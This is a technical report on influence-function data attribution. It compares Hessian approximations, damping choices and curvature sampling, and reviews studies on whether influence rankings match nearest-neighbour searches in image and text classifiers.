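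On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the gain was much clearer after averaging over several networks. The main problem was probably the differences between training runs, which a more accurate inverse for a single network can't remove. ASTRA also can't recover the part of the Hessian that the GGN drops. Early in training, dropping that part harmed attributions more than the other approximations did in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

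The same work suggests that much of the benefit comes from flat directions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers restricted the solution to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was clearly lower when they left out the flatter directions, and it kept rising after the solver had converged in the sharp ones.

Stopping LiSSA early is therefore risky. It has about the same effect as adding $1/(\eta T)$ to the damping, where $\eta$ is the step size and $T$ is the number of steps. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.1, which is ten times the damping that Koh and Liang used for their small convolutional network. Before LiSSA's first step, the scores are usually plain dot products of gradients. This may be why some published comparisons found that LiSSA did no better than those dot products.

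### Estimating influence without a Hessian

It is also possible to avoid the Hessian completely. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* starts from the trained network and takes many small, noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the parameters close to where they started. At each step the program records the loss on the query and on every candidate example. The influence of $z$ on $q$, with the removal sign, is the covariance of the two losses over these steps:

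$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big).$$

If the two losses rise and fall together, removing $z$ should raise the loss on $q$.

The one-parameter model from the start of the report shows why this works. There, the influence formula predicted that removing the 8 would change the query's loss by −0.05. Without the penalty, the sampled parameter has mean 3 and variance 1/100, and the covariance between the loss on the 8 and the query's loss is −0.04995. In general, the main term of the covariance is the damped influence score divided by $n$, and the strength of the penalty determines the damping. The smaller terms depend on the second and higher derivatives of the losses.

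For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the covariance method and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, within the margin of error. Both did better than gradient similarity. In a language model with 14 million parameters, Pythia-14M, the results were quite different:

| Method | LDS, Pythia-14M |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 |
| Covariance of losses | 0.110 |

The covariance method did worst even after a wide search for good settings, probably because the sampling is hard to tune for language models. Of the other two methods, the one that included EK-FAC's curvature had an LDS only 0.023 higher, and the reported standard deviations are all above 0.1. Dropping the curvature altogether seems to have made little difference in this language model.

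Three problems limit how far these figures can be relied on. The paper's formula computes the rank correlation across queries within each retraining subset, whereas the usual LDS computes it across subsets for each query, so a method could score well partly by predicting which queries are hard. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network under study was trained for eight epochs but the retrained networks for only one. The LDS values also varied a lot between random seeds.

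The choice of approximation can change attributions even when the most influential training image stays the same. The covariance method and EK-FAC agreed on that image for three of four ImageNet photographs, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a training image helped or harmed. For a photograph of a lemon, they gave opposite signs to images of oranges.

The covariance method's main advantage is speed on large models. It was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, although it was five times slower on ResNet-9. Part of the speedup comes from fitting EK-FAC on a million data points and then scoring only 400 passages for 18 queries. Fitting it on fewer points would have taken less time.

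### Are influence functions fragile in deep networks?

These results help with an older dispute about whether influence functions work in deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared influence scores with the effects of removing single training examples. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, they could use the exact Hessian. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened a network from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell with depth.

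The pattern was similar for larger networks. On MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.69 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 0.36 for ResNet-50. Basu and colleagues attributed the low correlations to several causes, including the sharper curvature of deep networks and errors in the stochastic solver. Their evidence that the solver was at fault is weak, because on Iris it did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, although the gap grew with depth.

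The evaluation was also unreliable. Each of these correlations comes from a single test example and at most 40 training examples. With 40 training examples and no true correlation, the standard error is about 0.16. To save time, Basu and colleagues also continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch. As a check on ImageNet, they trained for two more epochs without removing anything, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million would be impossible to detect next to a change that large.

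In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They concluded that the evaluation method might have caused the apparent fragility. They also showed that rank correlation can mislead. Two networks both had a correlation of 0.85, but the predicted losses were close to the real ones in only one.

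On Iris, Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer, so their result is less of a contradiction than it seems. In that setup, depth affects only the last layer's inputs, and the loss is convex in the retrained parameters. For larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that the correlation fell sharply, and they couldn't identify where the evaluation fails.

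Later work partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues avoided most of the evaluation problems by retraining from scratch, leaving out half the data at a time and averaging over 50 seeds. The LDS still fell with depth, even with the exact Hessian, so a perfect solver wouldn't remove the problem with depth, at least in small networks. But the ASTRA results for ResNet-9 suggest that, in convolutional networks, poor approximations made influence functions look much worse than they are. Neither study tested a network as deep as ResNet-50, so it is still unclear how well an accurate influence score would work there.

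### Better approximations with a small curvature sample

None of these experiments varied the size of the curvature sample, so they don't show whether a better approximation still helps when the sample is small. Hong and colleagues used all their training images. ASTRA drew its batches from the whole training set, and for ResNet-9 it drew 25,600 images from a set of 3,072, enough for more than eight passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 comparison in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* fitted EK-FAC on the full dataset even when scoring only a small part of it.

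With a small sample, the order of the methods could well reverse, because a more faithful approximation has more quantities to estimate. In Hong and colleagues' main network, 100 images could reveal curvature in at most 900 of about 3,000 directions. K-FAC requires estimating only two small matrices for each layer. Most have 16 or 17 rows, and 100 images are plenty to estimate those. The largest, for the 64 pixels that enter the first layer, has 65 rows, and its estimate would be noisier.

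Suppose K-FAC's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the exact ones whatever the sample size, while the correlation for the full GGN follows the earlier formula $\sqrt{1-p/m}$ with $p = 100$ dimensions. The full GGN would then do worse than K-FAC with fewer than about 280 examples and better with more. Real networks won't follow these numbers, but they probably have a similar crossing point. The flat directions make this more likely, because they seem to matter a lot for the LDS and are the hardest to estimate from a small sample.

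If all of ASTRA's batches came from one small sample, it would approach the wrong inverse, as LiSSA would, and stopping at EK-FAC's answer might be better. Fitting EK-FAC on a small sample but drawing the batches from the full training set would avoid this, because ASTRA's later steps can correct a rough start.

Testing this would take little extra compute for anyone who has already computed an LDS, because the retrained networks don't depend on the curvature sample. Hong and colleagues could reuse all 5,000 of their retrained networks, estimate each approximation from 100, 400 and 1,617 images, and see where the ranking of the approximations changes.

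## When does the influence formula become a nearest-neighbour search?

Every influence ranking is already a similarity search of some kind. If $G$ is the GGN, the damped inverse splits into two equal factors, and the score becomes a dot product of two transformed gradients:

$$s(z,q)=\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(z),\qquad \phi(z)=(G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to compare influence functions with simpler similarity measures. Four conditions are enough to guarantee that the search returns the query's neighbours in the last hidden layer, as in Yadav and Chaudhuri's nearest-neighbour explanations. Estimating the curvature from a small sample can move the ranking towards or away from those neighbours.

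### Errors times features

A classifier's last layer multiplies the features $h$, the activations that enter it, by a weight matrix and turns the result into probabilities $\pi$ with the softmax function. Let the prediction error be $r=\pi-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the weights is then $rh^{\top}$, which contains every error multiplied by every feature. Comparing the gradients of two examples therefore gives

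$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z)=(r_q^{\top}r_z)(h_q^{\top}h_z),\qquad \cos\big(\nabla L(q),\nabla L(z)\big)=\cos(r_q,r_z)\,\cos(h_q,h_z).$$

A nearest-neighbour search uses only the feature cosine, $\cos(h_q,h_z)$. Suppose a network gives the query probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its label is class 1, so its error is $(-0.3,0.2,0.1)$. Two training examples each have a feature cosine of 0.95 with the query. The first is also in class 1 and has an error of $(-0.1,0.05,0.05)$, so its gradient has a cosine of 0.93 with the query's. The second gets the same probabilities as the query but belongs to class 2, so its error is $(0.7,-0.8,0.1)$ and its gradient cosine is −0.86. The nearest-neighbour search ranks the two examples equally, but gradient similarity puts them at opposite ends of the ranking.

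If two examples have the same label, the cosine between their errors is between 0.5 and 1. It is 0.5 if, say, the network confidently mistakes one cat for a dog and another for a frog. If the labels differ, the cosine is between −1 and 0.5, and it is positive only if the network wrongly favours the same third class for both examples.

With two classes, the cosine between errors is always 1 or −1. If the features are also non-negative, as they are after a ReLU activation, ranking by gradient cosine puts the examples with the query's label first, in the same order that a nearest-neighbour search would give them.

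Earlier layers add terms that the last hidden layer's activations don't capture. The gradient of any fully connected layer is also the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals that reach its outputs, so gradient similarity over the whole network is a sum of such products. In a word-embedding layer, only words that occur in both texts contribute to the similarity.

The choice of layer can matter a lot. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, 2022) measured the average cosine similarity between different texts' gradients in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. It was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so last-layer gradients distinguish the texts less clearly. They then removed the training texts with the highest TracIn scores and retrained the network. The output for the correct class fell by an average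 of 0.077 when the scores came from the first layer, 0.065 when they came from all layers, and 0.016 when they came from the last.

### How the inverse Hessian changes similarity

Including the Hessian changes how the score measures similarity. If K-FAC's product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ describes the last layer's curvature well, the undamped score is

$$s(z,q)\approx(r_q^{\top}A^{-1}r_z)(h_q^{\top}B^{-1}h_z).$$

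Here $A$ describes curvature at the layer's outputs and $B$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over the training data. (The matrix $A$ is invertible only on vectors whose entries sum to zero, which include all prediction errors.) The matrix $B^{-1}$ gives less weight to feature combinations that are large throughout the training set and more to rare ones.

This can even change the sign of the similarity. Suppose there are two features and

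$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_q=(1,0.2),\qquad h_z=(0.2,1).$$

The dot product of the features is 0.4, but $h_q^{\top}B^{-1}h_z$ is about −2.8. The two features nearly always rise together in the training data, so the difference between them is what distinguishes an example, and that difference has opposite signs in $z$ and the query. In a two-class model, $z$ would then harm the query if they had the same label and help it if they had different labels.

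This is how a training 7 could harm the prediction for a test 7 in Koh and Liang's logistic regression. They also removed parts of the formula to test how much each mattered. Without the training example's error, the formula gave high influence to many images that the model already fitted well and that should have scored close to zero. Removing the inverse Hessian as well left only the dot product of the images, with a sign set by the labels, and these scores differed widely from those of the full formula.

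### Four conditions

The influence ranking becomes a cosine nearest-neighbour ranking when all of these hold:

1. The gradients include only the last layer's weights.
2. The damping is far above every eigenvalue of the Hessian, or the identity replaces the Hessian.
3. The method normalises the gradients, so that their length doesn't count.
4. The candidates have similar errors, so that $\cos(r_q,r_z)$ is positive and about the same for all of them.

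The first three conditions reduce the score to $\cos(r_q,r_z)\cos(h_q,h_z)$, apart from a constant factor. The fourth makes the error term $\cos(r_q,r_z)$ roughly constant, which leaves $\cos(h_q,h_z)$, the cosine between the features.

Yadav and Chaudhuri's last-layer scores met the first condition. But the standard influence score doesn't normalise gradients, and a random pool of CIFAR-10 images contains ten classes with many kinds of error.

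How large the damping must be depends on the network. The damped inverse multiplies the gradient by $1/(h+\lambda)$ in a direction with curvature $h$. If the largest eigenvalue is $h_{\max}$, these multipliers differ by at most a factor of $1+h_{\max}/\lambda$, so damping of ten times the largest eigenvalue keeps them within 10% of each other.

Damping that looks small can still outweigh the Hessian when a network is very confident. For example, if a logistic regression on features of length 1 gives every training label a probability of 99.9%, each example's curvature is $0.999\times0.001$, so no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 0.001. Damping of 0.01 is then at least ten times the largest eigenvalue, and the Hessian barely affects the ranking.

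Influence can also fall with distance because the model itself makes predictions by comparing inputs. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. This model compares a new image with stored training images and gives nearby ones more weight. A training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test image, to almost nothing for distant images. When the test image was a fish, nearby fish mostly helped the model recognise it and nearby dogs mostly hindered it.

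The other classifier was Inception v3, a large image network, with only its top layer trained on these photographs. Its influence scores followed pixel distance much less closely, and some of the most helpful training images for a test image of a fish were of dogs. Last-layer influence can therefore rank examples with a different label among the most helpful. Koh and Liang measured distance only in pixels, so their result doesn't show how well the scores match neighbours in the network's own features.

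### Outliers and neighbours with another label

Lack of normalisation is probably the most common reason influence lists differ from neighbour lists. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, and two training examples have errors in the same direction as the query's. One is a close neighbour, with a feature cosine of 0.95 with the query and an error of length 0.01, because the network fits it well. The other is an outlier, with a feature cosine of 0.3 and an error of length 0.9. The dot product of the gradients is proportional to 0.0095 for the neighbour and 0.27 for the outlier, so the outlier's score is about 28 times as high.

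Hanawa and colleagues compared several measures on six image, text and tabular datasets. They checked how often the highest-scoring training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the query. In a harder version, they merged the original classes into two groups, trained the model to predict the group, and checked whether the highest-scoring example came from the query's original class.

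| Measure | Top example in predicted class | Top example in original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of last-layer features | 89% | 64% |
| Gradient cosine | 99.6% | 75% |
| Gradient dot product | 70% | 40% |
| Influence score | 37% | 31% |
| Normalised influence score | 78% | 66% |

The last four rows separate the effect of normalisation from that of the Hessian. On the first test, normalising raised the success rate by 30 percentage points without the Hessian and by 41 points with it. Dropping the Hessian raised the rate by 22 points with normalisation and by 33 points without it. Both changes made the top example more likely to share the query's class. But the test measures whether an explanation looks reasonable to a user, and the example that most affects the prediction may belong to another class.

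For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that the unnormalised measures selected only the rare examples with extremely long transformed gradients. The same few images came up repeatedly for queries of different classes.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, developed the normalised influence score to deal with this problem. They ask which training example changes the query's loss most for a given overall change to the model. If the limit applies to the parameters, the answer is to divide each score by the length of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. If it applies to the expected squared change in loss, the score becomes

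$$\frac{s(z,q)}{\sqrt{s(z,z)}},$$

which ranks examples by the cosine between $\phi(q)$ and $\phi(z)$. It meets the normalisation condition but keeps the Hessian.

Across 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary influence score ranked only 2,279 different training images first, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.43. The normalised score ranked 8,336 different images first, with an average probability of 0.93, so its top examples were more specific to the query and more typical of the training set.

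Using only the last layer isn't enough to produce neighbours, as one of their examples shows. They trained a network to predict the language of a surname and computed influence on its last layer. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the six highest-scoring names without normalisation were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Jugai". With normalisation, the top six were all Russian names ending in "kov".

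Training examples that look more like the query don't necessarily have a larger effect on its loss. For each of 100 MNIST queries, Barshan and colleagues also removed the top example under each measure and retrained a logistic regression each time. The query's loss changed by an average of 0.0106 when they removed the example with the highest ordinary influence, 0.0086 for the highest normalised score and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour, with standard errors between 0.0023 and 0.0028. The nearest neighbour seems to have mattered about half as much as the most influential example, although 100 queries are too few to be sure. Removing the most influential example moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the one with the highest normalised score, so much of the most influential example's effect wasn't specific to the query.

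Influence functions sometimes give no ranking, whereas a nearest-neighbour search always returns a list, whether or not the examples on it affected the prediction. In a two-dimensional toy problem in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), every training point had an influence score of exactly zero for the query.

### How damping changes the ranking

A two-parameter example shows how much damping it can take to turn an influence ranking into a neighbour ranking. Suppose the query gradient is $(0.8,0.6)$, the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, and there are two training examples with gradients $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$. The cosine with the query is 0.8 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, so $a$ is the closer neighbour. The damped scores are

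$$s(a)=\frac{0.8}{10+\lambda},\qquad s(b)=\frac{0.6}{0.1+\lambda}.$$

| Damping | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 6.0 | $b$ |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.55 | $b$ |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.059 | $b$ |
| 29.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 | equal |
| 100 | 0.0073 | 0.0060 | $a$ |

The order changes only when the damping exceeds 29.6, about three times the larger eigenvalue. With a damping of 1, ten times the smaller eigenvalue, $b$ still ranks first by a wide margin.

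Bae and colleagues explain what damping means for the question that the score answers. It has the same effect as adding a penalty to the retraining problem:

$$\min_\theta\;R(\theta)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The penalty keeps the retrained model close to the old one. If the damping is much stronger than the curvature, the solution is approximately

$$\theta-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

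which is a single small step that makes the model worse on $z$. Gradient similarity predicts what this step does to the query.

Bae and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty on a multilayer perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST. With more damping, the solver became more accurate, and so did the assumption that the network responds linearly. But the gap between ordinary retraining and retraining with the penalty grew. Strong damping therefore makes the calculation more reliable but moves it further from the leave-one-out effect.

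Damping can also act as a filter on the eigenvalues. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, where they introduced LoGRA, write each gradient in terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors $e_j$ and eigenvalues $h_j$, with the component along $e_j$ equal to $c_j\sqrt{h_j}$. The score is then

$$s(z,q)=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}\,c_{q,j}\,c_{z,j}.$$

They show that the average of $c_j^2$ is about 1 in every direction, assuming that the average of $\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$ over the training data approximates the Hessian well and that query gradients follow the same distribution as training gradients. Every direction therefore counts about equally on average when there is no damping. Damping weights each direction by the fraction it adds to the effective dimension, so directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ barely count.

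This is consistent with the multiplier $1/(h+\lambda)$ being largest in flat directions, because gradients are usually short there. The undamped multiplier $1/h$ makes up for this exactly, but damping makes the multiplier too small to do so. In the two-parameter example, $b$ is unusual because its gradient is long in a flat direction. Its $c^2$ there is 10, and if the average is 1, at most a tenth of training examples can have a value that high.

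In practice, damping often exceeds most of the eigenvalues but not all of them. Choe and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. Suppose a layer has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 9,900 of 0.0001. The average is about 0.01, so the damping is about 0.001. The 100 sharp directions keep 99.9% of the weight they would have without damping, and the flat ones keep 9%. The score mostly ignores curvature in the flat directions, which make up 99% of the total, but it still rescales the sharp ones. It would reduce to gradient similarity only if the damping were well above 1.

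The best attributions often come from damping between the two extremes. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the damping and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. The LDS often rose and then fell as they increased the damping. In one experiment, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

No single rule based on the eigenvalues, such as setting the damping to their median, worked well for every model and dataset. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore propose an indicator that needs no retraining. With $F$ as the average of $\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$ over the training set and $g$ as the gradient of the model's output for a query, it is

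$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg.$$

One rule is to choose the damping for which the average of $\xi$ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5. In many of the reported tests, this gave an LDS close to the best value. $\xi$ approaches 1 when damping is so strong that curvature no longer matters, so the rule avoids reducing the influence score to gradient similarity.

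Stopping an iterative solver early, which acts like extra damping, can change the order too. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the result after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $h$, the multiplier is

$$\frac{1-\big(1-\eta(h+\lambda)\big)^{T}}{h+\lambda}.$$

After one step, it equals $\eta$ in every direction, which gives plain gradient similarity. In the two-parameter example, with damping of 0.01 and a step size of 0.09, $a$ leads $b$ by 0.072 to 0.054 after the first step. After the second step, $b$ leads by 0.107 to 0.079. After 100 steps, $b$'s score is 3.4, well below its final value of 5.5.

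### What happens when the sample misses a direction

With weak damping, the ranking can depend on which directions the curvature sample happens to include. Take the same example with damping of 0.01, and suppose the sample may contain no examples with curvature in one or both directions:

| Curvature sample | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures both directions correctly | 0.08 | 5.5 | $b$ |
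| Misses the second direction | 0.08 | 60 | $b$ |
| Misses the first direction | 80 | 5.5 | $a$ |
| Misses both directions | 80 | 60 | $a$ |

If the sample misses the second direction, $b$'s lead grows, which moves the ranking further from the neighbour ranking. If it misses the first, the closer neighbour, $a$, ranks first, but only by accident, because its score is 1,000 times too high. If it misses both, the scores are exactly 100 times the gradients' dot products.

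Which error is more likely depends on how many training examples contribute to the curvature in each direction. Suppose every example contributes to the first direction, but only one in 100 contributes to the second, and each of those has a curvature of 10 there. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of these rare examples, which gives $b$ a score of 60. It has a 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives the correct score of 5.5, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives 2.9. The score of $b$ can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it never falls below the score of $a$.

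For $a$ to rank first, the sample would have to miss the sharp direction. That is plausible only if a few examples supply most of the curvature in that direction, which can happen when a network is confident about nearly all its training data.

When the damping is tiny compared with the curvature that the sample does measure, the directions it misses dominate the score:

$$s(z,q)\approx\frac1\lambda\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}P\,\nabla L(z),$$

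where $P$ keeps only the part of a gradient that lies outside the sample's directions. If the sample covers so few directions that $P$ removes very little, the result is close to gradient similarity. Removing little is harder than it sounds, because gradients tend to share their sharpest directions, and even a small sample will find those.

This makes it hard for a small curvature sample to produce a neighbour ranking unless the damping is strong. In a full ResNet-18, the rank limit means that a sample of 1,000 images misses nearly all the parameter directions, so the scores could approach gradient similarity, but across all the layers, not just the last layer's features. The same sample can cover a last layer with 512 inputs. There, sampling adds noise to the scores but doesn't replace the Hessian with the identity unless the measured curvature is below the damping.

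### Examples inside the curvature sample

When damping is small, including a training example in the curvature sample lowers its score. This happens because the example adds curvature in the direction of its own gradient, and the inverse of the curvature matrix gives less weight to that direction.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the method estimates curvature as the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the sampled gradients $g$, a common substitute for the GGN. Let $M$ be the damped estimate from the other sampled examples in a sample of $m$. Adding $z$, with gradient $g_z$, changes the estimate to $M+g_zg_z^{\top}/m$. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after such an addition, gives

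$$s_{\text{inside}}(z,q)=\frac{s_{\text{outside}}(z,q)}{1+g_z^{\top}M^{-1}g_z/m}.$$

Suppose the sample has ten examples, the damping is 0.01 and the query gradient is $(0.6,0.6)$. Training example $c=(1,0)$ is in the sample, $d=(0,1)$ isn't, and no other sampled example has a gradient component in either direction. By symmetry, $c$ and $d$ should score the same. But $c$ adds curvature of 0.1 in its own direction, so it scores $0.6/0.11=5.5$, while $d$'s direction has only the damping, so $d$ scores $0.6/0.01=60$. With damping of 1, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.60.

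Larger samples reduce the effect, but weaker damping can restore it. For a gradient of length 1 in a direction that no other sampled example shares, a sample of 1,000 examples lowers the score by a factor of 1.1 when damping is 0.01 and by a factor of 11 when damping is 0.0001.

The effect extends to examples that resemble the sampled ones. The score depends only on an example's gradient, so an exact duplicate outside the sample gets the same low score as the sampled original. If the sample contains some of the query's close neighbours, all the training examples like them can drop in the ranking, and the influence list will look less like a neighbour list than it should.

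A milder form of this problem exists even when the Hessian comes from the whole training set. In linear regression, the true effect of deleting an example grows with its leverage, the share of curvature it supplies in its own direction, but the influence score omits leverage. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a case in which deleting the highest-leverage point changes the prediction most, but the influence score ranks another point first.

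*TICDA* (2026), a method for models that predict from a table of examples in their input, derives the correction for ridge regression on fixed features. The exact effect of deleting an example is its score divided by one minus its leverage, plus a smaller term. The average leverage is below the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 100 dimensions and 50,000 examples, it is below 0.002, so the correction is usually negligible. With fewer examples than dimensions, the leverages approach 1 and the ordinary score becomes inaccurate.

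A small curvature sample creates these high leverages artificially. An example that supplies 0.2% of the curvature in its direction across the training set may supply 90% of it in a sample of 1,000. Researchers can avoid treating sampled and unsampled candidates differently by estimating the curvature from examples they don't intend to score. They can also divide each sampled example's score by one minus its leverage in the sample, which gives the score it would have had if it had been left out of the sample. In the ten-example case, the leverage of $c$ is $0.1/0.11$, or about 0.91, so dividing its score of 5.5 by one minus its leverage gives about 60, the same score as $d$.

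## How often do influence functions and nearest neighbours choose the same examples?

Influence functions and nearest neighbours seldom choose the same examples when influence functions search the whole training set. In the most direct count, only about 1 to 3% of the top examples in the two lists were the same, although normalising the influence scores raised this to about a third for one simple model. If Yadav and Chaudhuri suspected that the two methods pick the same examples, the evidence is mostly against them. A list of examples that resemble the query would not necessarily be a bad explanation, though, because models may learn most from such examples.

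### Rank correlations in text classifiers

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, asked whether a similarity search that takes little compute could replace influence functions. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (6,920 training sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and classifying sentence pairs (10,000 pairs from MultiNLI).

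They then scored 500 random training examples for 100 queries and computed the rank correlation between each pair of methods. The experiment used both kinds of subsampling, since the 500 examples were only 5 to 7% of the training data and LiSSA estimated the inverse Hessian from random batches.

Influence scores ranked the examples in much the same order as gradient dot products, and normalised influence scores ranked them in much the same order as gradient cosines. All four measures correlated only modestly with a nearest-neighbour search.

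When there are two classes, even a modest rank correlation can overstate how often two methods choose the same top examples. Suppose 250 of the 500 candidates share the query's class, and both methods rank those 250 above the rest but order the examples within each class at random. Their average rank correlation is 0.75, but their top-ten lists share only 0.4 examples on average.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that the Hessian may be unnecessary, since leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of training examples. But their set-up could also have produced this result. In a two-class model, the last-layer influence score and the gradient dot product are both proportional to the training example's error, so a few large errors can dominate both rankings.

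They also used a large scaling factor to help LiSSA converge, which has the same effect as taking small steps. With a step size of 0.0001, damping of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, LiSSA gives a flat direction only 5% more weight than a direction with curvature 1, whereas the exact inverse would give it 101 times as much.

Counts of shared examples in the top 10 and top 50 showed the same pattern. The overlap was very high between influence scores and gradient dot products, between normalised influence scores and gradient cosines, and between neighbour searches by Euclidean distance and by cosine. The neighbour searches retrieved different examples from those retrieved by the gradient methods.

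Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used each training example as a query, either unchanged or with one token added, removed or replaced, and checked whether each method ranked the original example first:

| Method | SST, unchanged | SST, one token removed | MultiNLI, unchanged | MultiNLI, one token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours by cosine | 100% | 67% | 100% | 38% |
| Neighbours by dot product | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
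| Influence score | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Normalised influence score | 96% | 65% | 93% | 33% |
| Gradient cosine | 96% | 65% | 93% | 33% |

For SST, 0.01% is about one training sentence out of 6,920. A method would get that result if it ranked the same sentence first for every query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute the result to a few training examples with very large gradients. The dot product of the features also did badly, so normalisation mattered more here than the choice between features and gradients.

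The test relies on the assumption that an example should be its own best explanation, which influence functions don't require. If the network already fits an example well, deleting that example may change its loss less than deleting an outlier would. The results for removed tokens are also hard to explain, because replacing a token also deletes the original, yet the cosine search still had a success rate of at least 99.8% when tokens were replaced.

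### Counting shared examples in image classifiers

Barshan and colleagues counted shared examples over the full training set, so no small pool could affect the result. They compared the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples from each method with the same number of nearest neighbours:

| Model | Influence score | Normalised influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.3–2.7% | 26–35% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.67–1.24% | 2.6–5.6% |

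Two random lists of 20 from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would share 0.04% of their examples on average, so the overlap for ordinary influence scores is at least 17 times what chance would give. Much of that overlap could come simply from both methods choosing images of the same class, since two random lists of 20 from the same class of 5,000 images would share 0.4%.

The higher overlap on MNIST makes sense because the logistic regression's only features are the pixels. For the CIFAR-10 network, Barshan and colleagues computed influence over all 24,234 parameters but seem to have measured distance between raw images. Neighbours in the last hidden layer might have overlapped more with the influence lists.

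Hanawa and colleagues' results set an upper limit on the overlap, though the study did not count shared examples. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the example with the highest influence score belonged to the predicted class for 9% of queries, and the nearest neighbour in the last layer did so for 99%. The two methods must have chosen different examples whenever only one of the examples was in the predicted class. They therefore agreed on at most 10% of queries, made up of the 9% where both examples could be in the class and the 1% where both could be outside it. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 10% and 78%, which give a limit of 32% by the same calculation.

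They trained each CIFAR-10 network on all 50,000 images, then on a random 5,000 of them, and scored only those 5,000. This setup was unusual because the other 45,000 images had also shaped the network but could never appear in an explanation.

The low overlap also fits Guo and colleagues' finding that the 5,000 nearest neighbours included only about a fifth of the most influential sentence pairs.

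### Does removing neighbours change predictions?

Different lists can still have similar effects. For 50 queries per task, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the top 50 or 500 examples on each list and retrained BERT. The table shows how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell on average:

| Removed examples | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MultiNLI, 50 removed | MultiNLI, 500 removed |
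|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Neighbours by Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Neighbours by cosine | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Highest influence scores | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Highest normalised influence scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Neither method was better overall. With 50 removals on SST, most of the differences were about as large as the standard deviation across random removals, which was around 0.02. On MultiNLI, removing 50 examples had more effect when they were chosen by nearest neighbours, but removing 500 had more effect when they were chosen by influence scores.

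The large drops may come partly from a change in class balance. Five hundred examples are 7% of the SST training set, and most of those at the top of a list probably share the query's class, so removing them also makes that class rarer. The random removals came from all classes, so they don't control for this. Removing 500 random examples of the predicted class would show how much of the drop comes from class balance.

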